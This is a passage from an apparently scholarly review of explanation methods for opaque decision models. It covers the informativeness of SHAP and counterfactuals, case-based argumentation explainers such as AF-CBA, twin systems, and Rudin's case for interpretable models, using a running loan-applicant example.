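Researchers still disagree about which method to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) contrasts those who recommend the interventional method almost everywhere, because the alternative confuses association with causation, with those who prefer the observational method for managing risk. The second group objects that interventions test a model on combinations that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years of work experience. The interventional method gives a better answer to an applicant who wants to know why the model refused him, but an auditor might still want the observational one. If the model ignored ethnicity but the observational method gave it a large credit, the auditor would have reason to look for another feature that stood in for it.

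### What an explanation reveals about other cases

An explanation can be correct about one decision without showing how the model treats anyone else. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They start with all the models a user considers possible, such as all decision trees. A prediction rules out the trees that would have predicted something else, and an explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative only if, with some probability above zero, the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of outputs on a random sample of cases.

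They prove that several popular methods fail this test when the model can be arbitrarily complex. SHAP is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is a decision tree. Counterfactual explanations are uninformative if the user knows only that the model's score is a differentiable function, one with a definite slope at every point. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that an income of 35,000 would have brought approval. If the model can be arbitrarily complex, it might still refuse someone who earns 36,000.

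The same methods become informative when the user knows that the model is simple enough. For example, SHAP works for trees of limited depth, and counterfactuals work when the score cannot change too quickly. An explanation that follows the model is therefore useful only if the user also knows something about how simple or stable the model is. This makes Cynthia Rudin's argument for using interpretable models in the first place more appealing.

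### Same predictions, different explanations

An explanation of one model may not fit another, even if the two make the same predictions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reports 93,510 comparisons between models that agreed in their predictions, across 24 datasets. In 35.4 per cent of them, SHAP ranked the features very differently (a rank correlation below 0.5). The rankings were mostly similar for models of the same type but often differed between tree-based and linear models. In one example, both types rated a defendant as high-risk, but the main factor was prior convictions for the tree-based model and age for the linear one.

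Two models can make the same predictions through different reasoning. A tree-based model can let education count for more when an applicant also has experience, while a standard linear model has to add the two separately. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if matching predictions implied matching reasoning, an explainer that treated two such models differently would have to be unfaithful. Here, though, giving the same reasons for both would conceal a difference that would matter as soon as the models disagreed on a case.

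Even models of the same design can reach the same prediction in different ways. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares image classifiers that have nearly the same accuracy and predict the same class for an image. Models with different random starting values often relied on markedly different parts of the image. Some quality tests for explanations miss such differences. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) shows that a test based on a fixed "correct" answer can give a high score to the same explanation for two models that weigh the features differently.

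*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that even a perfectly faithful explanation depends on which model happened to emerge from training. A rejected applicant might reasonably ask why one model's logic should matter to him when another, equally accurate model would have used different logic. It matters if he wants to know why he was rejected, because that logic produced the decision, however accidental it was, but it doesn't show that he deserved to be rejected.

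### If there is no single true reason

Some critics go further and doubt that a model's decision has a true reason that an explanation could follow. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that a complicated model generally has no unique internal reason for a decision, because there is no single mathematically correct way to divide responsibility among the features. They found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person when they used a common type of opaque model trained on German credit data.

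Experiments on very small networks support this view. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched for circuits, parts of the network that could do the whole job alone, and found 85. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 interpretations as a series of logical steps. None of the networks in their wider experiments had exactly one such interpretation, and larger networks usually had far more. Networks that had to learn several tasks at once had fewer. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

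Even when a model has many correct explanations, others can be wrong. Every valid interpretation of the XOR network has to use both inputs, so an explanation that mentioned only one would be wrong. Similarly, an auditor can change only a defendant's race and see whether the bail model's output changes. If it does, an explanation that rules out any role for race is false, whether or not the model has one true reason for its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that no explanation of a complex model will be perfectly faithful, and propose asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular use.

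Bordt and colleagues also do not use their argument to defend looser explanations. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as developers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank facing an applicant who suspects discrimination. Developers can learn from several different explanations, but a bank can choose whichever is hardest to contest. An independent explainer would let the bank choose the case base as well, giving it even more freedom.

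An independent explainer can be defended against the charge of misdescribing the model if its output is not presented as a description of the model. Whether that prevents false trust depends on how readers understand the explanations. Lakkaraju and Bastani warned their law students that the explanations showed only correlations, and most of those who saw no mention of race or gender trusted the model anyway. But the researchers also presented each one as an explanation of the model. They did not test whether students would have been more careful if the same reasons had come with a clear statement that the model might have used others.

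## How can an explainer work without looking inside the model?

Prakken and Ratsma's explainer takes its reasons from past decisions instead of the model's internal workings. Peters and colleagues later named the method A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation (AF-CBA). It can construct an argument for almost any output a model produces, but readers have to assume more in some cases than in others to accept the argument.

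### Arguing from precedent

AF-CBA descends from HYPO, a program for American trade secrets law that Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley developed in the 1980s. Cases with very different facts can be alike in law. Bench-Capon (2017), in *HYPO'S legacy*, describes a line of decisions in which courts treated a scaffold, a coffee urn and a bottle of aerated water as similar because all three were dangerous without looking it. HYPO therefore compared cases on 13 dimensions, legally relevant aspects such as how many outsiders the plaintiff had told about the secret. As the value of a dimension changes, it favours one party more and the other less.

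HYPO had only 33 past cases, too few for statistics, so it produced arguments. One side cites a precedent, the other responds, and the first replies. In a dispute over the manufacture of blind rivets, the plaintiff could cite *Space Aero v Darling*, which an earlier plaintiff had won. The defendant could respond that this plaintiff, unlike the one in *Space Aero*, had disclosed secrets to outsiders. The defendant could also cite two equally close cases that defendants had won.

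A successor called CATO replaced dimensions with factors, which are either present or absent, and added ways to play down a difference between two cases. Suppose the defendant in the precedent deceived the plaintiff, while the defendant in the new case bribed an employee. The plaintiff can argue that both are questionable ways to get a secret, so the difference hardly matters.

Prakken points out in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* that HYPO and CATO generated debates but did not determine who won. Horty's theory of precedent fills that gap by defining when past cases force an outcome. In one version of the theory, a court's stated reasons can extend a precedent's reach. If the court held that deception alone was enough for the plaintiff to win, the precedent also covers later plaintiffs who, unlike the first, took no security measures.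 Prakken and Ratsma use the other version, in which only the facts and the outcome count. This version suits training data because the labels come without reasons.

AF-CBA also uses argument for a different purpose. HYPO generated arguments for both sides, and Horty's theory derives an outcome from the precedents. AF-CBA takes the outcome from the model and looks for the best case for that outcome.

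### Relevant differences and best precedents

A case in AF-CBA consists of an outcome and a value for every feature. Each feature has a direction, which the method represents as two opposite orderings of its values, one for each outcome. For example, an income of 42 is better for approval (a) than an income of 40 and worse for refusal (r), so 40 ≤ₐ 42 and 42 ≤ᵣ 40. The notation ≤ₛ, where s is either outcome, also applies to whole cases.

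The directions make it possible to compare cases that are not identical. Prakken and Ratsma took the idea of explaining a decision through an argument game from Kristijonas Čyras and colleagues, whose method uses features without directions. Under that method, the lender's decisions on A and G would not contradict each other, because two decisions can do so only when the cases have identical features.

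When a precedent does not force its outcome for a focus case, the method needs to know where the focus case falls short. The features on which it does so are the relevant differences. Following the definition that Peters and colleagues gave in 2026, they are:

diff(p, f) = the set of features d for which v(d, p) ≤ₛ v(d, f) does not hold

Here p is the precedent, f is the focus case, s is the outcome of p, and v(d, p) is the value of feature d in p. Prakken proves that a case base forces an outcome exactly when it contains a precedent with that outcome and no relevant differences. For the two loan applicants, with only A and B in the case base, the differences are as follows.

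| Precedent | Outcome | Relevant differences from C | Relevant differences from D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Approval | None | Debt, years employed |
| B | Refusal | Income, debt, years employed | Income, debt, years employed |

The ordering has to follow the precedent's outcome, even if the model gave the focus case the opposite outcome. The formula that Peters and colleagues printed in 2023 uses the focus case's outcome instead. Since the model refused C, that formula would make A differ from C on all three features, even though A forces approval of C.

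To argue for an outcome, the method starts from a best precedent. This is a past case with that outcome, chosen so that no other past case with the outcome differs from the focus case in only a strict subset of the same relevant ways. Prakken and Ratsma's original version considers only citable cases, where the focus case is at least as strong for the outcome as the past case on one or more features.

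### The argument game

The explanation takes the form of a game between two imaginary players. The proponent defends the model's output and the opponent attacks it.

| Move | Player | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Cite p | Proponent, to open | The focus case should get the same outcome as p |
| Worse(p, x) | Opponent | The focus case is weaker than p on the values in x |
| Cite q | Opponent | q is a counterexample, a precedent with the opposite outcome |
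| Compensates(p, y, x) | Proponent, in reply to Worse | The focus case's stronger values in y make up for the weaker ones in x |
| Transformed(p, p′) | Proponent, in reply to a counterexample | With its differences played down, p becomes p′, which has no relevant differences from the focus case |

The opponent may not cite a counterexample q if p is clearly the closer match, meaning that p's relevant differences are a strict subset of q's. A player with no move left loses. The explanation the user receives is a winning strategy for the proponent, a tree with an answer to every move the opponent could make.

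The rules come from Phan Minh Dung's theory of abstract argumentation, which studies which arguments can be accepted when some attack others. The proponent has a winning strategy exactly when the opening citation belongs to the set Dung calls the grounded extension. It starts with the arguments that nothing attacks and repeatedly adds those it defends until there are none left to add.

Applicant D, whom the model approved, makes for a short game. The proponent cites A. The opponent replies with Worse(A, {debt 15, years 4}), because D owes 5,000 more than A did and has worked for a year less. The proponent answers with Compensates(A, {income 42}, {debt 15, years 4}), which asserts that D's higher income makes up for both. The opponent cannot cite B, because D differs from B on all three features and from A on only two of them. (In the 2022 version, which compares values as well as features,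 the opponent could cite B, and the proponent would reply by transforming A.)

Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues define this compensation formally, in *Justification in Case-Based Reasoning*, as replacing A's values with D's wherever D is weaker. This produces a hypothetical precedent, A′, with an income of 40, a debt of 15, four years of work and an approval. If the lender had approved such a person, precedent would force approval for D. Prakken and Ratsma call this kind of replacement "rather crude", and the example shows why. A′ keeps A's income of 40, so it would support approval even for someone without the extra 2,000 in income that was supposed to compensate for D's weaknesses.

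In the game for C, whom the model refused, the proponent cites B, the only refused case. The opponent can reply with Worse(B, {income 45, debt 8, years 6}), since C is weaker for refusal on every feature. The proponent then needs a feature that makes C a stronger case for refusal than B. There is none, but the rules allow the compensating set to be empty, so the proponent plays Compensates(B, ∅, {income 45, debt 8, years 6}). In effect, the proponent argues that C is better than B on every feature but still not good enough.

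The opponent can also cite A, a weaker applicant whom the lender approved. The proponent answers with Transformed(B, B′). B′ has an income of 45, a debt of 8, six years of work and a refusal, so it is identical to C. The proponent therefore has to justify refusing C by supposing that the lender has already refused someone exactly like C.

This game depends on the 2026 definition of a best precedent, which lets the proponent cite any case with the right outcome. Under the 2022 rules, the proponent cannot cite B for C, so the game cannot start. If B had owed 8, as C does, the proponent could cite B and the game could start. C would still not be a stronger case for refusal than B on any feature, so the compensation would still be empty.

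### Why the proponent can always win

Prakken and Ratsma prove that the proponent has a winning strategy for any best precedent, provided that the case base contains a citable case and every Worse move has at least one permitted reply. They call a framework that meets the second condition explanation-complete. The proof considers what the precedents force:

1. If they force only the model's outcome, the proponent cites a precedent with no relevant differences. The opponent has no weakness to point to and no counterexample that matches as closely, so the game ends at once.
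2. If they force both outcomes, the opponent can cite a counterexample that also has no relevant differences. The proponent replies with Transformed(p, p), because p already fits the focus case without any changes.
3. If they do not force the model's outcome, the opponent can play Worse or cite a counterexample. The proponent answers the first with a compensation and the second with a transformation. No move in the game attacks either answer.

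The third part matters most, and it holds because Prakken and Ratsma's rules let the opponent point out a weakness but not object that a compensation is unconvincing. The theorem therefore guarantees a winning argument for bad decisions as well as good ones.

Van Woerkom and colleagues prove that a precedent wins the game in exactly two situations: when it forces the outcome, and when the compensation rules allow the focus case's better values to make up for its worse ones. So whoever writes the compensation rules decides which compensations are acceptable before the game is played. Van Woerkom and colleagues note that the rules in Prakken and Ratsma's experiments allowed every compensation.

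Disagreement between the precedents and the model therefore shows up in what the reader has to accept for the argument to work, and never as a lost game.

| Outcome forced by precedent | What the reader has to accept |
|---|---|
| The model's outcome only | The directions of the features and the a fortiori rule |
| Both outcomes | One precedent over another that fits equally well |
| Neither outcome | A compensation for the focus case's weaknesses |
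| The opposite outcome only | A decision that contradicts an existing precedent |

The only real failure to explain is the one that C meets under the 2022 rules, where the case base has nothing to cite.

### Judging a compensation

AF-CBA records that one set of values is supposed to make up for another, and the user judges whether it does, unless someone supplies reasons in advance. Prakken and Ratsma call their method "top-level" because it leaves those reasons for others to add.

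Prakken and Ratsma's version for yes-or-no factors shows what such reasons might look like. The proponent can substitute a similar factor for a missing one, as CATO did with bribery and deception, or cancel a new factor that favours the other side. For example, it helps the defendant if people could work out the secret by taking the product apart, but the plaintiff might argue that the bribery outweighs this. Prakken and Ratsma suggest that such an argument could rest on a general preference for honesty over economic competition. A user could then dispute that preference.

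Without such an account, a compensation can look arbitrary. One of Prakken and Ratsma's sample explanations concerns a classifier's prediction that a telephone customer will stay with the company. The precedent is a customer who did stay. The new customer has been with the company for three months less and has spent 21 dollars less in total, both of which make leaving more likely. To compensate, the explanation lists differences that favor staying. He shares the membership with a partner, pays 7 dollars less a month, pays by automatic transfer, and is a man, while the precedent was a woman. His sex is on the list because Prakken and Ratsma set each feature's direction automatically, from its correlation with the outcome. Few people would accept sex as a reason for a loan decision, and the method cannot distinguish correlations that are reasons from those that are not.

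Compensation rules of this form also don't depend on how large a difference is. Suppose the lender had approved another applicant with an income of 41, a debt of 1 and 20 years of work. If the proponent cited that applicant in support of D, the compensation would again be an income of 42 for a debt of 15 and four years of work. The gap is far wider than between D and A, but the rule includes only D's values, so anyone who adopts it for A has to accept it here too. Van Woerkom and colleagues use a similar example about age, and propose a relation between whole cases instead, so that a rule can depend on the precedent's values as well.

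### Is this only rationalisation?

Van Woerkom and colleagues warn that a justification is likely to be a rationalisation if it does not reflect the real reasons for the decision. They conclude that the orderings, the compensation rules and the choice of precedents must all be faithful to the model. Some later variants move towards this by using the model's outputs.

Explanation completeness makes this criticism more serious, because AF-CBA starts from the conclusion and is almost certain to find an argument for it. If the model had refused D, AF-CBA would have found a winning argument for refusal too.

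Prakken and Ratsma accept that their explanation can depart completely from how the model works. They answer that the argument reveals the assumptions under which precedent would support the output, and that users can reject those assumptions. For example, the proponent can win both possible games for D, but the reader has to accept much more when the proponent defends refusal. To defend approval, the proponent only has to make the claim about D's higher income. To defend refusal, the proponent has to cite B, play an empty compensation for all three features, and deal with A as a counterexample. AF-CBA also gives an opponent the job of listing a decision's weak points, which people usually leave out when they rationalise it.

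Applicant C, an opposite-forced case, is a harder test, but the answer works well on the simple case base. Although the game is meant to defend the refusal of C, anyone who reads all of it finds a good argument against the refusal: the lender approved B, C is a better applicant than B in every respect, and the proponent has no reply to this.

Empty compensations also seem to be rare when the output is right. Prakken and Ratsma ran the method on 500 cases from each of three datasets, using the recorded outcomes as the outputs to explain. Only one of the 1,500 cases needed an empty compensation for every best precedent.

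But the compensation is not always empty when a decision contradicts precedent. Suppose the lender had also refused H, who had an income of 50, a debt of 30 and one year of work. H is now the best precedent for refusing C, because C earns less than H did. The proponent can claim that C's lower income makes up for having 22,000 less debt and five more years of work. This claim has the same form as the one for D, and a busy loan officer might accept it. A still forces approval for C, but this appears in the game only as a counterexample, which the proponent then defeats.

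The game alone is therefore a poor way to present a case like C's. The explanation should make explicit that precedent forces the opposite outcome. Prakken and Ratsma want to state in their explanations whether the outcome is forced and, if not, what would force it. Their three sample explanations begin with such a statement, but none covers a case in which precedent forces only the opposite outcome.

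The answer to the rationalisation charge is weakest where the precedents and the model agree. For example, a model might refuse an applicant with an income of 28, a debt of 25 and no work history because of her neighbourhood. Precedent B also forces refusal, so the explainer cites it and the game ends. The explainer needs no compensation, so the reader has no questionable assumption to reject and no hint that the neighbourhood mattered.

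Such short games are common. Prakken and Ratsma used data on mushrooms, telephone customers and applicants to graduate school, again with the recorded outcomes as the outputs. With the full datasets, the proponent could open with a precedent that had no relevant differences in 99.8 per cent of the mushroom cases, 91.5 per cent of the telephone customer cases and 92 per cent of the graduate school cases. The opponent could still cite a counterexample in some of these cases, but none of them needed a compensation, so the part of the method that exposes assumptions about trade-offs went unused most of the time. Prakken and Ratsma see this as a drawback too, and suggest also showing the user some cases with the opposite outcome and how they differ.

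AF-CBA is best understood as a test of whether a decision fits past practice. C can learn from it that the refusal is out of line with A's approval, but not why the model refused. The assumptions it lists are those the decision would need, and they may have nothing to do with what the model computed.

Rudin raises a different objection to explainers that work separately from the model. She argues that such an explainer must be less accurate than the model, since otherwise it could replace the model, and that it may lead users to reject correct predictions. Prakken and Ratsma reply that AF-CBA makes no predictions of its own and only constructs arguments for the model's. *Justifications Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (2022) takes the same position. The game itself makes no predictions, but a user who learns that precedent forces approval for C has in effect received a second opinion.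 If the model correctly refused C because of something the three features do not capture, the second opinion could lead the user to reject a correct prediction, as Rudin warns. How often this would happen depends on how often the model is wrong when precedent contradicts it.

### Limits of the method

AF-CBA handles only two outcomes. A lender that can approve, refuse or ask for a guarantor would have to reduce its decision to two options before using the method.

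The assumption that each feature always favours the same outcome is especially problematic when directions are set automatically. In Prakken and Ratsma's example, purple mushrooms are more likely to be edible only if they are large, but simple correlation would make purple count in favour of edibility for small ones too. Peters and colleagues give the example of blood pressure, which can indicate illness when very high or very low, so neither direction is right. Many models are useful because they can learn such patterns, and Prakken and Ratsma leave open how well their method suits those models.

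Another difficulty is that a focus case often has many best precedents. Suppose the case base also contained E, whom the lender approved with an income of 60, a debt of 15 and three years of work. D is weaker than E only on income, and weaker than A only on debt and years employed. Neither set of differences contains the other, so both are best precedents for D. If the proponent cites A, the reader must accept that a slightly higher income makes up for more debt and less work. If the proponent cites E, the reader must accept that one more year of work makes up for 18,000 less in income. A loan officer might find the first assumption reasonable and the second absurd, but which one the reader sees depends on chance or the lender's choice.

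In Prakken and Ratsma's full datasets, the average focus case had between 77 and 106 best precedents. Van Woerkom and colleagues reduced this to between two and six with a stricter definition. It selects the precedents with the fewest relevant differences and, among those, the ones that share the most values with the focus case. For D, it would select E over A, because E has one relevant difference and A has two. Van Woerkom and colleagues admit that the definition is somewhat ad hoc. It counts features regardless of how much they matter or how far apart the values are, which is why it leads to the less plausible argument here.

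The explanations can also be long. The sample explanation for one poisonous mushroom is a table of 21 features, most of them the same in both cases. Prakken and Ratsma suggest that future versions use fewer features or show the user fewer of them.

Nobody yet knows how well people understand these arguments. Prakken and Ratsma did not test them on users, and in 2026 Peters and colleagues still listed a systematic user study as future work. Prakken and Ratsma cite an experiment by other researchers which suggested that people may see a decision as less just when it is explained through similar cases than when it is explained in another way. Their hopeful interpretation is that people may have understood these explanations better and so found more to object to. The experiment did not measure understanding, so its results cannot show whether they are right.

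## Should the explainer move closer to the model, or replace it?

AF-CBA takes only the model's output, which it has to defend. Other case-based explainers also use the model's feature weights, its earlier decisions, or measurements of which features affect its output most. Each addition brings the explanation closer to what the model does, but also removes some of the disagreements that make an independent explainer useful as a check. Rudin instead argues from the gap between explainer and model that people should stop using opaque models for serious decisions.

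### Borrowing the model's feature weights

A twin system pairs a neural network with a case-based explainer that runs on the same data. Keane and Kenny (2019) define the two as separate programs in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*. The network makes the predictions, and the explainer finds past cases to explain them. The only link between them is a description of what the network has learned, usually a set of feature weights, which the explainer uses to search for similar cases.

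The search normally uses the nearest-neighbour method, which measures how far the new case is from every past case and returns the closest ones. The weighted version multiplies the difference on each feature by that feature's weight before adding up the results. A twin system that explains a house price therefore shows houses that are similar on the features that most affect the network's output, and that sold for about the predicted price.

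Around 1999, a Korean group extracted the weights by setting one feature at a time to zero and averaging the change in the network's output over the training data. This gives the same weights for every case. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, calculated new weights for each case because a feature's effect can vary between cases. For example, blood alcohol rises for a while after the last drink and then falls, so an extra half hour can raise one person's predicted level and lower another's. The two researchers fitted a linear model around the case, much as LIME later did, and used its coefficients as weights to search the real training cases.

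In *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks Using Case-Based Reasoning*, Kenny and Keane (2019) compared several weighting methods and found that one of their own worked best. This method multiplies the activity of each of the network's internal units by the strength of its connection to the predicted class. As *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) explains, the search then tends to find cases that the network would put in the same class based on similar features.

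A twin system can reveal the source of an error. Keane and Kenny's *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (2019) gives an example in which a network misclassified a handwritten 6 as a 0. The twin system retrieved training images that were labelled 0 but looked very much like a 6, which suggests that the network had learned the mistake from its data. AF-CBA could not have produced this explanation, because no single pixel counts for or against a digit.

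The loan example shows what a twin system can hide. Suppose the lender had also refused J, who had an income of 46, a debt of 28 and two years of work, and that the model refused C almost entirely because of a quirk in how it treats incomes around 45. The extracted weights might then be 0.9 for income and 0.05 each for debt and years of work.

| Past case | Outcome | Difference from C in income, debt and years | Distance with every weight at 1 | Distance with the model's weights |
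|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Approval | 5, 2, 1 | 8 | 4.65 |
| J | Refusal | 1, 20, 4 | 25 | 2.1 |

With equal weights, the nearest case is A, whose approval counts against the model's decision. With the model's weights, it is J, so the refusal appears to have support. C does learn from these weights that income drove the decision. But A still forces approval for C, and the explanation no longer mentions A. People who see the misread digit can compare the images themselves, but a loan officer who sees only J's record has no similar way to check the explanation.

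A twin system can still retrieve a case whose outcome is the opposite of the network's prediction. But Kenny and Keane present a match between the retrieved cases and the network's predictions as a success, so a developer would normally treat a mismatch as a fault in the weights and try to remove it.

It is also unclear how much the retrieved cases help people. Keane and Kenny note that users need to know enough about the subject to see why a case is relevant. Their survey found only 21 distinct twin systems among 1,102 search results, and they report that under 1 per cent of papers on case-based explanation included a controlled user study. One group found that showing cases made users more satisfied with a system, but satisfied users may still miss its mistakes.

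### Using the model's own decisions as precedents

AF-CBA normally takes its precedents from the training data, but the owner may keep that data secret, staff may not be allowed to see it for privacy reasons, or it may no longer exist. Peters and colleagues had met some of these problems at the Netherlands police, and in 2023 they proposed using the model's own earlier decisions as precedents instead. Each time the model classifies a case, the explainer adds the case and the model's output to its case base, where later explanations can draw on them.

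They tested this on records of 7,032 telephone customers, some of whom had left for another company (churn). They split the customers randomly into two halves, trained a classifier on one half, and ran it on the other half one customer at a time, adding each prediction to the case base. They repeated this three times and averaged the results. For comparison, they also built case bases from the same customers with their true labels.

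To remove all contradictions from the case base, Peters and colleagues would have had to delete an average of 240 of the 3,516 customers with the true labels, and fewer with the predicted labels. They suggest that most contradictions come from exceptional customers, and that the classifier tends to give these customers the ordinary outcome instead of their real one. The number of customers with a precedent that had no relevant differences barely changed from about 2,435 with the true labels. They conclude that the case base with predicted labels has no serious adverse effects.

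Their measurements cannot fully support that conclusion, because they count precedents and contradictions without testing whether the explanations would alert anyone to a wrong prediction. The classifier's accuracy averaged 77 per cent, so nearly a quarter of the precedents probably had the wrong outcome. Some of the apparent improvement in consistency came from those errors.

Two kinds of disagreement can disappear in this way. One is a contradiction in the lender's own records, such as the approval of A and the refusal of G. A model that classified both might well approve both. The other is a disagreement over a mistake the model repeats. Suppose the model had already refused K, who had an income of 46, a debt of 7 and seven years of work. K is stronger than C on every feature, so K's refusal forces refusal for C. The new case base does not include the lender's approval of A, and C's refusal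 now has a precedent only because the model made the same mistake twice.

The new case base does make it possible to check whether the model is consistent. If the model had approved someone weaker than C, that approval would force approval for C and show an inconsistency. The training labels cannot show this, because they record only what the lender did.

Peters and colleagues leave open whether it is better to justify a misclassification with precedents that are presumably correct or with precedents from the same classifier, which may also be wrong. They see the second option's closeness to the model as an advantage, and insist that users should know which kind they are getting. The better choice seems to depend on what the user wants to find out. A user asking whether C should have had a loan needs the true labels, because a repeated error is no evidence for refusing her. The model's predictions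 are needed to check whether it treats similar applicants alike.

### Taking trade-offs from the model

In the original AF-CBA, the proponent can assert, without giving a reason, that D's higher income makes up for more debt and less work. *Justifying Black-Box Predictions with Domain Knowledge* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, 2025) requires a reason in the form of a preference, a statement that one set of features outweighs another.

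A preference can have conditions and exceptions. In the running example, a classifier labels an incident as terrorism. The incident involved a more sophisticated weapon than the precedent did, which counts against terrorism, but it also had more casualties. An expert might hold that casualties outweigh the weapon if there were at least four. Another might object that this fails for extremely sophisticated weapons, and the first might reply that it holds even for those if there were at least 30 casualties. The explainer determines which of these arguments survive, and lets the casualties compensate for the weapon only if the preference survives.

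Experts can supply the preferences, but Peters and colleagues also derive them from data:

1. A rule-learning program called RIPPER produces readable rules for predicting the outcome. The conditions of each rule pick out a group of cases.
2. For each group, the method calculates SHAP scores from the opaque model. It squares them, so that positive and negative scores both count, and averages them over the group.
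3. It adds up the scores for each set of features and compares the sets. Set X outweighs set Y in that group if (score of X − score of Y) ÷ score of Y is greater than a chosen threshold.

Suppose the scores in D's group are 10 for income, 2 for debt and 1 for years employed, and the threshold is 2. Debt and years employed together score 3, so the result for income is (10 − 3) ÷ 3, or about 2.3. This is above the threshold, so income outweighs the other two and the proponent may use it to defend D's approval. If income had scored only 6, the result would have been 1 and the defence would have failed.

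Peters and colleagues use the opaque model's scores because scores from the rule learner would widen the gap between the model and its justification. The explanation becomes less arbitrary, since a compensation now needs a stated preference that people can dispute. But the preference comes from the same model whose decision it is used to justify. If the model relies too heavily on income, the method will rank income above other features and use that ranking to justify the model's decisions. A loan officer who would have seen the claim about D as a bare assumption in the original version now sees it supported by a reason that looks like independent knowledge of lending.

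The scores also measure how much a feature matters across a group. They do not show whether 2,000 more in income makes up for 5,000 more in debt.

Peters and colleagues tried the method on a database of terrorist incidents, to predict whether an attack was a suicide attack. RIPPER produced 56 stable rules, which allowed up to 115,192 distinct preferences. In one of these, the year and the number of terrorists killed (a score of 5.85) outweighed the number of people wounded and the ransom amount (0.34). An expert might question whether the year is a reason at all, but Peters and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could check every preference in a list that long.

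The preferences do not affect which outcomes the precedents force. A has no relevant differences from C, so it forces approval for C regardless of the preferences. This version therefore preserves the cases in which precedents force opposite outcomes, while both other designs can hide them.

### Rudin's argument for replacing the model

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that no adjustment of this kind will solve the problem. Her argument has four premises and a conclusion:

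1. If an explanation matched everything the model computes, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the model as well.
2. An explanation of a model that people still need must therefore be wrong in some cases.
3. People who cannot tell which explanations are wrong cannot trust the explanations, and so cannot trust the model either.
4. Models that people can understand directly are often just as accurate.
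5. For high-stakes decisions, developers should therefore build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones.

The first premise is strongest for an explainer that imitates the whole model, as TREPAN's decision tree does. If the tree always gave the same answer as the network, a bank could use the tree and discard the network. But an explanation of a single decision can be correct without being able to replace the model. An auditor who finds that changing only a defendant's race reverses the model's output has learned something true about the model, but could not use that fact to decide the next case.

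To support the third premise, Rudin considers an explainer that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time and is therefore wrong 10 per cent of the time. Users can detect these errors if they see both outputs. An explainer that gives the right output for the wrong reason is harder to detect. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. ProPublica's explanation may therefore have made COMPAS look more biased than it was, whereas Lakkaraju and Bastani's explanations made a biased model look respectable.

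The fourth premise is an empirical claim about how well models perform. Rudin reports that three simple rules based on age and past crimes predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff mistype 1 per cent of these, more than half of COMPAS forms will contain an error. In her own work on electricity failures in New York, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent. She and her colleagues gained much more by using interpretable results to find and correct problems in the data.

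Rudin limits this claim mainly to data with meaningful features, such as loan records. She had not found a high-stakes application that needed a completely opaque model, but accepted that one might exist. Peters and colleagues think such cases do arise in police work and counter-terrorism. They argue that if the interpretable model is not good enough, a trade-off is unavoidable and a justification after the fact is better than none. Rudin's conclusion is therefore a good default for loans and bail, where developers can build an interpretable model and compare it with the opaque one before they choose.

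### Does AF-CBA escape the argument?

Prakken and Ratsma reply to the claim that an accurate explainer would make the model redundant by saying that AF-CBA only constructs arguments for the model's predictions. This is a good reply. With empty compensations, AF-CBA can produce a winning argument for either outcome for the same applicant, so a lender cannot use it to decide which applicants to approve. But this also makes a winning argument weak evidence for the model's decision.

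The reply does not remove the worry about false reasons, because AF-CBA's arguments may have nothing to do with how the model works. Rudin suggests that researchers call approximations of a model summaries of its predictions, not explanations. Peters and colleagues similarly use the word "justification". A careful label can stop people from mistaking the argument for the model's reasoning, but it gives a lender no reason to keep an opaque model if an understandable one would perform as well.

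Prakken and Ratsma also say that the only way to find out which approach is right is to develop and test each one. In 2023, Peters and colleagues still stressed that AF-CBA was not a way to classify cases, but by 2026 they were testing whether it could replace the model.

### Precedent as the classifier

Peters and colleagues had to remove the empty compensation from AF-CBA before using it as a classifier, because it guarantees that the proponent can defend whatever outcome the model gives. A classifier has no given outcome, so the game must be played once for each outcome to find which one can be defended. If empty compensations were allowed, the proponent could normally win for both outcomes, and the results would not determine a classification.

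In the new version, the proponent may compensate for a weakness only with features that outweigh it according to a preference. The method approves D if income outweighs debt and years employed. The argument for refusing D fails because B is the only refused precedent, and every feature supports refusal less strongly in D than in B. If no preference favours income, neither outcome can win. C is approved with or without such a preference, because A forces approval and the argument for refusing her relied on an empty compensation.

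When neither outcome wins, or both do, the method uses a default. Peters and colleagues used the more common outcome in the data, which minimises errors if the sample is representative. They note that other defaults may suit some fields better, such as the outcome with the less harmful worst case, or the presumption of innocence.

They compared this classifier with a decision tree and a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees and is usually too complex to follow. One dataset covered 500 applicants to a master's programme. The other three had 7,000 cases each and covered telephone customers, terrorist incidents and people with COMPAS records. They tested AF-CBA with preferences that apply only under certain conditions, as in the 2025 paper, and with simpler global preferences based on SHAP scores for the whole case base.

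The table gives each method's accuracy, F1 and MCC, in that order. F1 here is an average over the two classes, so the rarer class counts as much as the common one. MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions unrelated to the truth. All scores are averages from five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set.

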